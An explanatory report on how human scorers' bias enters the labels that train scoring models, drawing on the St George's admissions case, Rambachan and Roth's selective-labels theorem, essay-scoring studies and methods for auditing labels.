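# Removing human bias from the labels that train scoring models

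## How human judgements become training labels

A scoring model is a computer program that takes in a case, such as an essay, a job interview or an X-ray, and returns a number or a grade. Many of these models learn from examples that people have already scored. Each example's score is its label, which the model learns to predict. Label bias is a systematic difference between the labels and what they should measure, when the size or direction of that difference varies between groups of people. For example, scorers introduce label bias if they give women's essays lower marks than equally good essays by men. A model that learns from those marks can apply the same bias to everyone it scores afterwards.

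One of the earliest known cases comes from London and involved no machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, wanted to reduce the work of deciding which applicants to interview. Most rejections came at this stage. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors turned down three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, while about 70 percent of those interviewed got an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to do the same, hoping it would also remove their inconsistencies. By 1979 its results matched the panel's gradings 90 to 95 percent of the time, and by 1982 it did all of the initial selection.

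In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, went to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average. It published its report on 25 February 1988. According to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), a minister told Parliament four days later that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. (IEEE Spectrum puts the number of applicants at 2,500.) The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 people is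 about an eighth of the number it interviewed.

According to the editorial, written within weeks of the report, Franglen analysed the choices that staff were making, wrote the program by hand, and modified it until its results came close to theirs. Later accounts often present the program as early machine learning. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, describes it as "trained from a sample data set of past screenings". Although a person did the fitting, the logic was still that of training, because the human decisions were the target and the program was tested by how closely it matched them.

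That makes the 90 to 95 percent figure less reassuring than the school's administrators took it to be. The sources don't agree on what it measured. The editorial calls it a correlation, meaning that the two sets of gradings rose and fell together, while IEEE Spectrum also describes it as agreement, meaning that the program and the panel gave the same applicant the same grade. Either way, the program was being judged by how well it matched a panel that discriminated. If Franglen had left out the penalties for names and sex, the program would probably have matched the panel less closely.

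### From a case to a score

When a training algorithm replaces Franglen, someone first picks the cases, say 10,000 school essays. A scorer (papers also say rater, grader, annotator or labeller) reads each essay and marks it from 1 to 6, and the mark becomes the label. The algorithm searches for a rule that produces something close to the label from features of the essay, such as its length, its vocabulary or numbers that a language model computes from the text. The rule can then score new essays, so no scorer has to read them.

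The school wants to know how well the pupils write. Writing quality is the concept here (a "construct" in research papers), and it can't be measured directly. The scorer's mark is a proxy, a measurable stand-in, as arrest is a proxy for crime. Ground truth would be the correct mark for each essay. For some concepts, ground truth exists but takes more work to obtain. A biopsy, for example, can show what a shadow on an X-ray was. With essays, experienced teachers may keep disagreeing, and then the correct mark depends on which definition of good writing someone chooses.

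Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, write label bias as an inequality. Let $Y^*$ be the value of the concept, $\tilde{Y}$ the label, and $G$ the group that a person belongs to. The labels are biased if, for some group $g_0$,

$$P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G = g_0) \neq P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G \neq g_0)$$

Label bias means that the labels are right more often for one group than for the other. Nobody can establish it from a dataset alone, because the dataset contains the recorded labels $\tilde{Y}$ but not the true labels $Y^*$. For example, a column of salaries can record pay accurately and still be a biased measure of skill.

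The inequality misses one important pattern. Suppose scorers wrongly fail 10 of 100 women and wrongly pass 10 of 100 men. The labels are 90 percent accurate for both groups, so the two sides of the inequality are equal, but the women are worse off. Li and colleagues' verbal definition, a systematic mismatch that differs between groups, covers this case and is the better guide.

### Why a larger dataset leaves the bias in place

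Scorers also make mistakes unrelated to groups, because they get tired or the text is ambiguous. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes this random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item with no consistent direction, from systematic error, which departs from the concept consistently and predictably. The distinction matters because training affects the two differently.

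Training usually means minimising a loss, a number for how badly the model fits its labels. The most common choice, as Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) explain in *Bias in Machine Learning*, is the sum of squared errors:

$$L(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of case $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $f(x_i)$ for the model's score. If three essays have identical features and the labels 3, 4 and 5, the model has to give all three the same score. A score of 4 gives a total squared error of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and a score of 3.5 gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.75. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero shows that the average of the labels always minimizes it. A flexible model with plenty of data therefore learns the average label for cases with the same features.

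Suppose that scorers mark one group's essays half a point low and also err at random by up to a point in either direction. An essay from that group that deserves a 4 gets the label $4 - 0.5 + e$, where $e$ lies between −1 and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, the typical size of a single random error (its standard deviation) is about 0.58 points, and the typical random error in an average of $n$ labels is $0.58/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.12 points for 25 essays and 0.006 for 10,000. Adding essays does not reduce the half-point bias, so the average approaches 3.5 rather than 4.

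Adding scorers doesn't remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another AI model's answers. The paper notes that neural networks can often be trained on labels with many random errors and perform only moderately worse, but standard training does not remove errors that all go in one direction. Scorers who work under the same conditions can all err in the same direction, and the reward model is then likely to learn their bias.

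When a team responds to an unfair model by collecting more labels, biased labels can make the model less fair. Li and colleagues tested this using US census records of whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, which was true of about a third of the men and a tenth of the women. They supposed that the real concept was something like the income a person's skills deserve, and simulated it by switching randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until both sexes had the same rate. They started with ten labelled people and added more one at a time, up to a budget of 200, using a method that picks new cases partly to shrink the gap between the sexes. Judged by the recorded labels, the model was more accurate for women and the accuracy gap shrank, but judged by the simulated concept, it was less accurate for women and the gap grew.

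The same reversal appeared in an experiment on 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had marked as offensive or not, comparing posts in African American English with all others. Both experiments were designed to favour this result. The first used invented ground truth, and the second used, for each post, the label from whichever available scorer had the largest accuracy gap between the two groups. They therefore show that more data can widen a gap that appears to be closing in a team's own figures, but not how often this happens in practice.

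### Three places where bias gets in

At St George's, the bias was in the panel's decisions. Human bias can also enter earlier, when people choose which cases to score and what to measure.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the first two of these a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model screens résumés for a yes or a no, and some candidates belong to a disadvantaged group B. Even the best possible rule makes mistakes, say on a third of candidates. Then only two-thirds of the group B candidates that rule would accept are good.

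A biased hiring manager marks some of the good candidates in group B as bad. Two-thirds of the group B candidates whom the best rule would accept are good, so marking one in four of the good ones as bad reduces the share of "yes" labels to a half. If the manager does this to more than one in four, the "no" labels outnumber the "yes" labels even among these candidates, and a model that minimises its errors on the labels will reject everybody in group B. The averaging model of the last section reproduced a half-point bias at the same size, but a model that outputs only yes or no can turn a partial bias into rejection of the whole group.

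The choice of cases can have the same effect even when every label is correct. Suppose two-thirds of group B are good candidates, but only one in three of them appears in the data, perhaps because the rest had other options and never applied. The data then includes good candidates equal to two-ninths of the group and bad candidates equal to three-ninths, so the model again rejects the whole group. A related problem is selective labels, which exist only for cases that a past decision-maker chose to act on. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to.

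The choice of what to measure comes before both. A college that wants successful students may train its model on grade averages, and a health system may use cost as a proxy for illness. These labels can be biased even if every grade and bill is accurate, because they measure something other than success or illness. Li and colleagues call this a construct gap. They distinguish it from cases where the target is right but the instrument works less well for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. This report classifies that as bias in the score given, treating the device as the scorer.

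These three sources of bias need different fixes. Better training for hiring managers, for example, won't add data on people who never applied. The sources can also occur together. A firm that uses past promotions to judge skill is relying on a doubtful measure, and biased managers may also have decided who was promoted.

### Deleting the group variable

Keeping sex and race out of a model's inputs may not remove the bias, because other features can reveal them. The national application form didn't ask about race, but the St George's program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Franglen built that step in by hand, but a learning algorithm can do the same without being instructed to, since it will use any feature that helps to predict the label. Hellström and colleagues mention area code and hairstyle as features that can stand in for race.

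In the half-point example, if the two groups were equal in size and the features gave no clue to who belonged to which, the model would average over both groups and take a quarter of a point off everyone, so the ranking would not change. The bias hurts one group to the extent that the features reveal who belongs to it.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies how biased labels affect models that score applicants. The researchers took 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. To simulate bias, they added a random amount with average $b$ to each man's score and subtracted a random amount with the same average from each woman's. They then trained models on the altered scores. The models' inputs excluded gender and were mostly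 text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from résumés, essays, letters and transcripts.

To measure bias they rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the model's scores for the two. For a model that perfectly learns the average corrupted label, the gap between the versions is

$$\text{gap} = \text{gap with honest labels} + 2b \times d$$

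where $d$ is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man changes between the female and the male version. With $d = 0$, deleting gender would have worked. They estimated $d$ at 0.91. At the largest corruption they tried, $b = 2.5$, the labels therefore added about 4.6 points in favour of men, on a scale where most applicants scored between 10 and 17. Under a policy of admitting the top fifth, the share of women fell to practically zero, and the true quality of the admitted class fell too. A five-point handicap is extreme, but the share of women was already dropping steeply at smaller ones.

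Removing gender cues from the text helped less than one might hope. A model using the original embeddings could tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 99.6 percent of the time. After the researchers neutralised names, pronouns and other obvious cues, it was still right 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The honest-label term may itself include a gender gap. Trained on the uncorrupted labels, the model scored the male versions about 0.64 points lower, with a wide margin of error, although the officers' own scores showed no significant gender gap once the researchers adjusted for qualifications. The researchers think the embeddings probably missed something that the officers valued and that was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute. A model can treat groups differently even when its labels are fair, so a gap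 in its scores does not prove that the scorers were biased.

Choosing the inputs instead of censoring them worked best. Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. These revealed little about gender, and the gap in scores between male and female versions of an application almost vanished. The researchers then made the corrupted scores favour applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of them men. The two versions of an application still got the same score, since both had the same major. But because the major was one of the 396 measures, the model learned to over-reward it, and the admitted class got weaker as the bias grew.

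## When a model copies its scorers' bias

In the examples so far, every prejudiced scorer has produced a prejudiced model. People who build these systems call this "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, tested it with a standard economic model of discrimination and found that it is wrong for a common kind of training data. With such data, the more prejudiced the decision-makers were against a group, the better the model treats that group. Whether this happens depends mainly on what the label records.

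### The officer's search rule

Their main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search for contraband. A find is worth 1 to the officer and every search costs $c$, so an unprejudiced officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least $c$. A prejudiced officer gets an extra payoff, $\tau$, from searching a Black pedestrian, and so settles for a lower chance:

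$$\text{search if } P(Y = 1 \mid X, U, R) \geq c - \tau R$$

$Y$ is 1 if the person is carrying contraband, and $R$ is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. $X$ is the information in the police record, such as age, place and time. $U$ is whatever the officer notices but doesn't write down, such as a nervous manner. The officer judges everyone's risk correctly, and prejudice only affects how much risk the officer requires before searching someone. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.

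A data scientist who trains a model on the records sees $X$ and $R$ but never $U$. The labels are also selective, because the records show whether someone carried contraband only if the officer searched that person.

Suppose half of a group of Black pedestrians with identical records show a suspicious signal. Of those, 30% carry contraband, compared with 10% of the other half, so the group's true rate is 20%. With a search cost of 0.2, an unbiased officer searches only the people who show the signal, because the threshold for a search is a 20% chance of finding contraband. A model trained on the results of those searches predicts 30% for the whole group, since the signal isn't among its inputs. A bias of $\tau = 0.1$ lowers the officer's threshold to 10%, so the officer searches everyone and the model predicts 20%.

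As the officer became more prejudiced, the model became more lenient toward Black pedestrians. Suppose white pedestrians carry contraband at the same rates as Black pedestrians and show the same signals. The officer still searches only half of the white pedestrians, so the model still predicts 30% for them. It therefore rates Black pedestrians as safer than white pedestrians who are just as likely to be carrying something.

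Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 1 says that this holds generally: as $\tau$ rises, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians falls or stays the same, and the prediction for white pedestrians doesn't move. To see why, let $\mu$ be the true rate among people with the same record, and let $U^*$ be how far the officer's estimate for one person lies above or below $\mu$. The officer searches a Black pedestrian when $U^* \geq c - \tau - \mu$, so the model learns

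$$\mu + E[\,U^* \mid U^* \geq c - \tau - \mu\,]$$

A larger $\tau$ lowers the threshold. The people who newly clear it all have a lower $U^*$ than those who already did, so the average $U^*$ of the people who clear it can't rise.

### Two labels that pass the bias on

The data scientist could instead train the model to predict the officer's decision to search. In the example, the model's prediction for the Black pedestrians rises from 50% to 100% as the officer becomes biased. Theorem 2 shows that this prediction never falls as $\tau$ rises, because a higher $\tau$ lowers the officer's threshold for a search, which only adds people to those searched.

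A third option is to count everyone the officer didn't search as innocent. Rambachan and Roth report that some medical models do something similar, which would mean treating untested patients as healthy. In the example, the rate of finds among the whole group rises from 15% to 20%.

| What the model predicts | Trained on | Unbiased officer | Biased officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found | People searched | 30% | 20% |
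| Decision to search | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, with the unsearched counted as innocent | Everyone | 15% | 20% |

In the last row, the biased officer's figure of 20% is the true rate, so the bias has made the prediction more accurate for this group. The model still harms the group unfairly, because it underestimates the rate for white pedestrians who carry contraband just as often, predicting 15%.

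Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on records of more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013 from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York police programme. They kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the unrecorded signal. They estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband on one part of the data, then "undid" half of the searches in the other part, using different thresholds for the two groups so that Black pedestrians made up from 80% to 95% of the searches that remained. As that share rose, the model of finds put fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, and the other two models put more of them there. The simulation shows that the effect persists in messy data, but it gives little evidence of whether real officers behave this way, because the simulated officers followed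 the search rule by design.

### What reversal depends on

The reversal occurs only if the officer acts on information missing from the records. If the officer used only the records, people with identical records would all face the same decision, and the model would learn the correct rate for anyone the officer searched. The reversal also depends on the kind of prejudice. Rambachan and Roth note that the result might differ if officers misjudge risk because of stereotypes or judge one group less accurately.

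The assumption most likely to fail is that officers record finds without bias. An officer might fabricate evidence against Black pedestrians or overlook what white pedestrians carry. In the worked example, a biased officer who searches everybody and falsely reports a find on one innocent person in eight raises the recorded rate from 20% back to 30%, which cancels the reversal.

In hiring, prejudice produces fewer labels for the targeted group instead of more, but the same argument applies. A prejudiced manager hires only the best Black applicants, who then perform better on average than the white applicants hired with similar CVs. A model that predicts performance from the records of past employees will therefore favour Black applicants.

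This result differs from Blum and Stangl's example in the last section, where missing data led a model to reject a whole group, because different people are missing. In their example, good candidates are missing from the data, so the group looks worse than it is, whereas Rambachan and Roth's manager keeps out weaker candidates, so the group looks better. A builder who knows only that a dataset has too few people from some group therefore can't tell which way the model will err.

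Selective labels occur in many fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists diagnostic testing, child welfare, credit, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. The problem changes when the model itself makes the decisions, a case that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes. The model scores each applicant, and the decision-maker learns the outcome only for applicants who score above a cutoff. If a lender's model wrongly scores some kind of borrower below the cutoff, the lender never sees whether such borrowers would repay, so it can't correct the error unless it accepts a few applicants at random.

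### Why human scores usually pass bias on

An essay mark, like the decision to search, is a person's decision, so a model that predicts marks is predicting the scorer's behaviour, including any prejudice. Selection doesn't help here either, because every essay in the training set has a mark, and a prejudiced scorer can't change which essays the model sees, only their marks. The same is true when people rate recorded interviews or choose between two AI answers. Rambachan and Roth point out that hiring models often use the human decision as the label too.

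Some labels fit both cases. For example, a firm might train a model on the annual ratings that managers give their staff. These ratings exist only for people the firm hired, which makes reversal more likely, but they are also human judgements, which makes inheritance more likely. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Inherited bias can also grow, as Blum and Stangl's hiring manager showed, when a yes-or-no model turns a partial bias into rejection of a whole group. The tipping point depends on how predictable the candidates are. Suppose the manager marks a share $\nu$ of the good candidates in group B as bad and never marks a bad one as good, and the best possible rule gets a share $\eta$ of candidates wrong. Among the group B candidates whom that rule would accept, the share with a "yes" label is then $(1-\eta)(1-\nu)$. Once this falls below a half, the model does better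 on its labels by rejecting them all, which happens when

$$\nu > 1 - \frac{1}{2(1-\eta)}$$

When $\eta$ is one third, this gives the one in four from the last section. If the best rule errs on 10% of candidates, the manager can mark down up to 44% of the good ones before any decision changes. If it errs on 45%, because it is hard to tell from the CVs who is good, marking down a little over 9% of the good ones is enough to get the whole group rejected.

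Below the tipping point, the model makes the same decisions it would have made with unbiased labels. A fairly large bias can therefore go unnoticed in a yes-or-no model until the manager becomes slightly more biased and the model rejects the whole group. Blum and Stangl assume that the manager wrongly marks down good candidates at random, but real prejudice is probably less even. If a manager marks down mainly the good candidates with unusual careers, the model could start rejecting people with such careers long before it rejects the rest of the group.

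### What scoring engines learn from essay markers

Scorers have habits other than prejudice. Severe scorers mark everything low, and central scorers give nearly every essay a middling mark. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing assessment to study how such habits affect scoring engines trained on the marks. They concluded that an engine may reproduce the habits in its training marks, and noted that people rarely examine the quality of those marks.

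Whether a severe scorer biases the labels depends on which essays they mark. If they mark a random tenth of the essays, every group loses about the same amount. But if they mark all the essays from one district, pupils there lose more than others, and the scoring model can learn to mark down whatever is typical of their writing. Statistical models can estimate each scorer's severity and adjust for it. A scorer who keeps to the middle of the scale disadvantages groups with many strong writers, because an essay that deserves a 6 gets a 5, and favours groups with many weak ones.

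In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018) looked for bias in the comments that scorers wrote to justify their marks. They found that this bias had an important effect on scoring models built from hand-made features, and proposed leaving the suspect essays out of the training data.

The most detailed work on differences between groups uses PERSUADE, a public collection of nearly 26,000 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. According to *Content vs. Form* (2026), trained scorers marked each essay from 1 to 6 in a double-blind process, with a third scorer to settle disagreements. North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, give the average human marks for the training essays:

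| Group | Average mark | Comparison group | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 3.47 | Boys | 3.24 |
| Black pupils | 3.16 | White pupils | 3.45 |
| English learners | 2.72 | Native speakers | 3.40 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 3.05 | Not disadvantaged | 3.69 |

The data don't show how much of each gap comes from the writing and how much from the scorers, so studies of PERSUADE instead test whether a model trained on the marks widens the gaps.

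Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a language model called XLNet on about 12,400 of the essays and tested it on 10,356 others. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. It penalises large disagreements most, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model scored 0.864 against the final human mark. Two human scorers scored 0.745 against each other, though the final mark is easier to match because it combines their judgements.

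Kwako and Ormerod then compared pupils from different groups whose essays had received the same human mark. The model scored girls 0.06 standard deviations above boys, and Black pupils 0.07 below white pupils. Both differences are less than a tenth of a point on the six-point scale. They were in the same direction as the gaps in the human marks, so Kwako and Ormerod concluded that the model had slightly magnified those gaps. The differences for English learners and economically disadvantaged pupils were larger, at 0.10, but not statistically significant. No difference within a single essay topic was significant either.

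A completely fair model would probably have shown a similar difference. Human marks contain random error, so some essays marked 4 deserved a 3. In a group with lower average marks, a larger share of the 4s are too high, so a model that judges the text correctly will score that group's 4s lower on average. If a share $e$ of the variation in marks is random error, comparing pupils with equal marks leaves a difference of roughly $e$ times the original gap. Given the agreement of 0.745, $e$ is probably about 0.25 for a single scorer's marks and 0.15 for the average of two. The gap between Black and white pupils is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so random error alone would leave a difference of 0.04 to 0.06, compared with the 0.07 observed. For English learners, it would leave 0.09 to 0.15, compared with the 0.10 observed. By this rough calculation, the model itself added very little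 to either difference.

Kwako and Ormerod also checked whether the features the model used for scoring revealed which group the writer belonged to. For nearly every topic and group, the features revealed this only weakly. A model tends to learn anything that helps predict its labels, so this is some evidence against a strong scorer bias tied to recognisable ways of writing. The exception was the distance learning topic, where the features identified English learners well.

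*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) reports what look like much bigger effects from another model trained on PERSUADE: −0.59 standard deviations for English learners and −0.51 for pupils with disabilities. Ormerod treats these as possible bias in the model. But the human scorers had already scored English learners' essays about half a standard deviation below average, and most of the −0.59 probably comes from that gap.

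North and Ormerod tested what happens when a model supplies most of the training marks. They trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on 1,559 human-marked essays and had it mark the other 14,035. Average marks fell for nearly every group, and the model gave few 6s. North and Ormerod say it was harsher on disadvantaged pupils, but their averages only partly support this. In the combined data, the gap between native speakers and English learners shrank from 0.68 to 0.58. When they doubled the number of human marks, the gap was 0.69. The clearest loss was for American Indian and Alaska Native pupils, whose average dropped from 3.18 to 2.99. These pupils had written only 68 of the training essays.

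### Copying a gap and widening it

If a model adds little bias of its own, it should reproduce the gap in its human scorers' marks. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, checked this with short science answers from grade 8 pupils in California, which human scorers marked 0, 1 or 2. For questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, the median gap between those pupils and the rest was 0.539 points in the human scores and 0.543 in the scores from a model trained on the usual mix of pupils. For questions with about 1,000 such answers, the gaps were 0.329 and 0.345. Neither difference between the human and model gaps was significant, but with only five to ten questions in each group, the tests could easily have missed a small difference.

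Guo and colleagues conclude that with enough data there is no AI bias, meaning no bias beyond what the human marks contain. They also cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang, in which a writing-assessment system replicated the human scorers' bias against English learners but added none of its own. An audit that treats the human marks as correct cannot detect bias that a model has copied exactly from them.

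For the smallest questions, which had about 200 answers from English learners, Guo and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of English learners and others. Its gap between the two groups was 0.373, compared with the scorers' 0.490, and it was about as accurate as a model trained on the usual mix. They count the smaller gap as a distortion, but it might be an improvement if the scorers had been marking English learners unfairly. We can't tell which from the marks alone. Training only on English learners' answers cut the gap to 0.143, but that model marked 54% of answers correctly, so its smaller gap is no evidence of fairness.

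*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a French study, reports that models trained on human scores showed no bias by language, gender or task, and links this to strong agreement among the scorers. That agreement suggests that random error was small, but it doesn't rule out a bias the scorers shared, because people with the same prejudice would also agree.

Models can also widen a gap in the scores they learn from. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained models on five questions from the same California test, using only 1% of the available training answers and repeating each run ten times. They compared how often English learners and other pupils got the top mark. On every question the model's gap was wider than the scorers', by 1.2 percentage points on average. The increase was between 3.4% and 9.0% of the scorers' gap. This doesn't really contradict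 Guo and colleagues, because repeated runs and very large test sets let Wang and colleagues detect differences that the earlier study would have missed.

The proposed explanation is that the training data contains too few top-scoring answers by English learners, typically less than 1% of all answers. Training minimises the average error over all answers, so a model can get those few wrong with almost no effect on the average, and it learns what a good answer looks like mostly from native speakers. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners reduced the average widening of the gap from 1.2 to 0.9 points, while adding 20 copies of answers already in the data left it at 1.2. These results fit the explanation, but the effect varied a lot between questions, and on one of them the real answers made the gap slightly wider.

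The labels may not have been to blame for the bias in an internal hiring model that Amazon once built, either. The model penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and most accounts blame prejudice in the company's past hiring. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have used such words as a substitute for something missing from its inputs, as they suspect their own admissions model did with signs of gender. If so, correcting the labels would not have removed the penalty.

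## Finding bias in the labels and adjusting for it

Before a team changes any labels, it needs to know whether they are biased, and whether the bias comes from a few scorers or all. Comparing scorers with one another identifies those who score differently from the rest, but it can't detect an error they all make.

Teams usually check labels by having two people score the same cases, then counting how often their labels match or calculating a statistic such as kappa. Suppose two scorers judge 100 essays perfectly, except that both take a point off every essay by a girl. They agree on all 100, and their kappa is 1. Two unbiased scorers who each get one essay in five wrong, by a point up or down at random, are both right on 64 essays and make the same mistake on another 2. They agree on only 66, so a team that chose its scorers by agreement would pick the biased pair.

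Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use two terms from the social sciences to explain the problem. Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it captures the intended concept. Agreement between scorers is evidence of reliability but not of validity. They reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed 10 researchers in North America who had worked on labelling projects. Ten interviews are too few to show how common a practice is, but they do show how a team can end up pursuing agreement at the expense of validity. Most of the interviewees who managed scorers tried to raise agreement, partly because they expected outsiders to judge the labels by it, though they admitted that high agreement doesn't make labels correct.

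One interviewee labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. Her team couldn't settle whether an exchange full of interruptions counted as one reference or three. They decided to label longer stretches of text, which they expected to improve agreement. But three references in one exchange now counted as one, and she thought the repetition was part of what makes such language harmful.

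Teams also use agreement to decide whose labels to keep. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) describes how Aspiring Minds, which sells automated job interviews, prepared its training labels. Each scorer rated 50 videos, and the firm dropped scorers whose ratings correlated with other people's at less than 0.5 and differed from them by an average of more than one point on a five-point scale. It then averaged the ratings of at least three scorers for each video. Dropping scorers who disagree with the others removes careless ones, but it would also tend to count against a fair scorer in a group of prejudiced ones, because the fair scorer's ratings would differ from the rest.

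### Five sources of bad labels

Another check is to give scorers the same cases again some weeks later. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and others, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive for language technology reported this "test-retest" reliability. One interviewee, asked about the check, did not know of it ever being done.

Having scorers mark the same essays a second time helps to explain why they disagree. If a scorer gives an essay a 3 in March and a 5 in April, the scorer is inconsistent. If two scorers each repeat their own marks but still differ from one another, they probably have different standards. There is no agreed waiting time between the two rounds. Rescoring is another test of reliability, not validity, because a prejudiced scorer may give the same prejudiced mark both times.

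The cause of a disagreement matters because it determines the remedy. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble:

| Source | What went wrong | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The scorer didn't follow the instructions | Retrain scorers, give feedback, or remove some scorers |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle what the label should be | Improve the instructions or the categories |
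| Impossibility | The case itself contains too little information | Process the data differently, or drop the case |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the scorer's own values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of scorer did the work, such as an AI model in a survey of human preferences | Remove the scorers who don't belong |

All five can look the same in a spreadsheet. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error, rejected the work and refused to pay for it, when the task was more likely ambiguous or impossible. Replacing the scorers wouldn't have fixed the task. Letting scorers mark a case as impossible to score is a simple precaution that helps separate gaps in the data from gaps in the instructions.

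The scheme has no separate row for prejudice. It mostly belongs under subjectivity, since it works through a scorer's beliefs and assumptions, and the remedy is then to improve the instructions. But if the instructions already tell scorers to ignore accents and someone marks an accent down anyway, that's an error, and retraining or removing the scorer makes more sense. The scheme helps a team choose a remedy for a bias it has already found, but it is less useful for finding one, because a prejudice that all the scorers share produces no disagreement to investigate.

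Harvey and colleagues also describe a check called discriminant validity, which tests whether labels contain information that they shouldn't. In widely used datasets for testing language understanding, for example, researchers could predict which worker had written an example. That was clearly a fault, because the worker's identity has nothing to do with the concept being measured. The check is harder to use for group bias, because if marks help to predict a pupil's sex, the scorers may be prejudiced or the essays may really differ.

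### Tests that hold the work constant

Under US employment rules, adverse impact is presumed when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *using machine bias to measure human bias*, point out that selection rates alone reveal little about the quality of the decisions. If the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, a manager who makes no mistakes can still fail the test. A manager can also pass it by choosing weaker candidates from the disadvantaged group while rejecting qualified ones.

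The cleanest way to test scorers for bias is to have them score the same work under different names. For example, a researcher could print 100 essays twice, once under a girl's name and once under a boy's, and give the copies to scorers at random, with no scorer getting both copies of an essay. The two sets of essays are identical, so apart from chance, any difference in their average marks comes from the names.

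A small test is enough to detect a large bias. In the earlier half-point example, a single mark had a typical random error of 0.58 points. The difference between two marks then has a typical error of about 0.82 points, which falls to about 0.08 when averaged over 100 essays. A half-point bias is six times that size, so the team would be very unlikely to miss it. A bias of a tenth of a point would need around 270 essays just to reach twice the typical error. The test needs even more essays if some scorers are stricter than others.

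Dong and colleagues cite fundraising research with a similar logic, which found that African American founders were significantly less likely to get money than white founders whose projects had identical characteristics. But a name test measures only the effect of the name. If scorers also dislike a dialect, the test misses that bias because both copies of the essay contain the dialect. Rewriting one copy in standard English wouldn't solve this, because the copies would no longer be the same piece of writing.

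In blind rescoring, a second set of scorers marks the original essays without names, and the team compares the gap between groups in the two sets of marks. If girls score half a point lower than boys when the names are visible but the same when they are hidden, seeing the names probably caused the gap. If the gap stays, the result is ambiguous, because the scorers may still be able to tell which group a writer belongs to. Isley and colleagues' admissions model could usually predict this even without the obvious cues, and human readers may pick up some of the same hints.

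A team can choose how much of a job applicant scorers see or hear in an interview. Teodorescu and colleagues gave 100 recorded interviews with job applicants to 926 people in the United States, recruited on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each person judged three interviews and was randomly assigned to read a transcript, hear the audio or watch the video. For the main question, they rated how likely they would be to hire the applicant, from 1 to 7.

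Average scores for audio and video didn't differ significantly in either country. This reveals little about bias, because the average wouldn't have changed if seeing the applicants had helped the men and hurt the women by the same amount. The working paper also leaves out the transcript group, which would be needed to measure the effect of hiding both face and voice.

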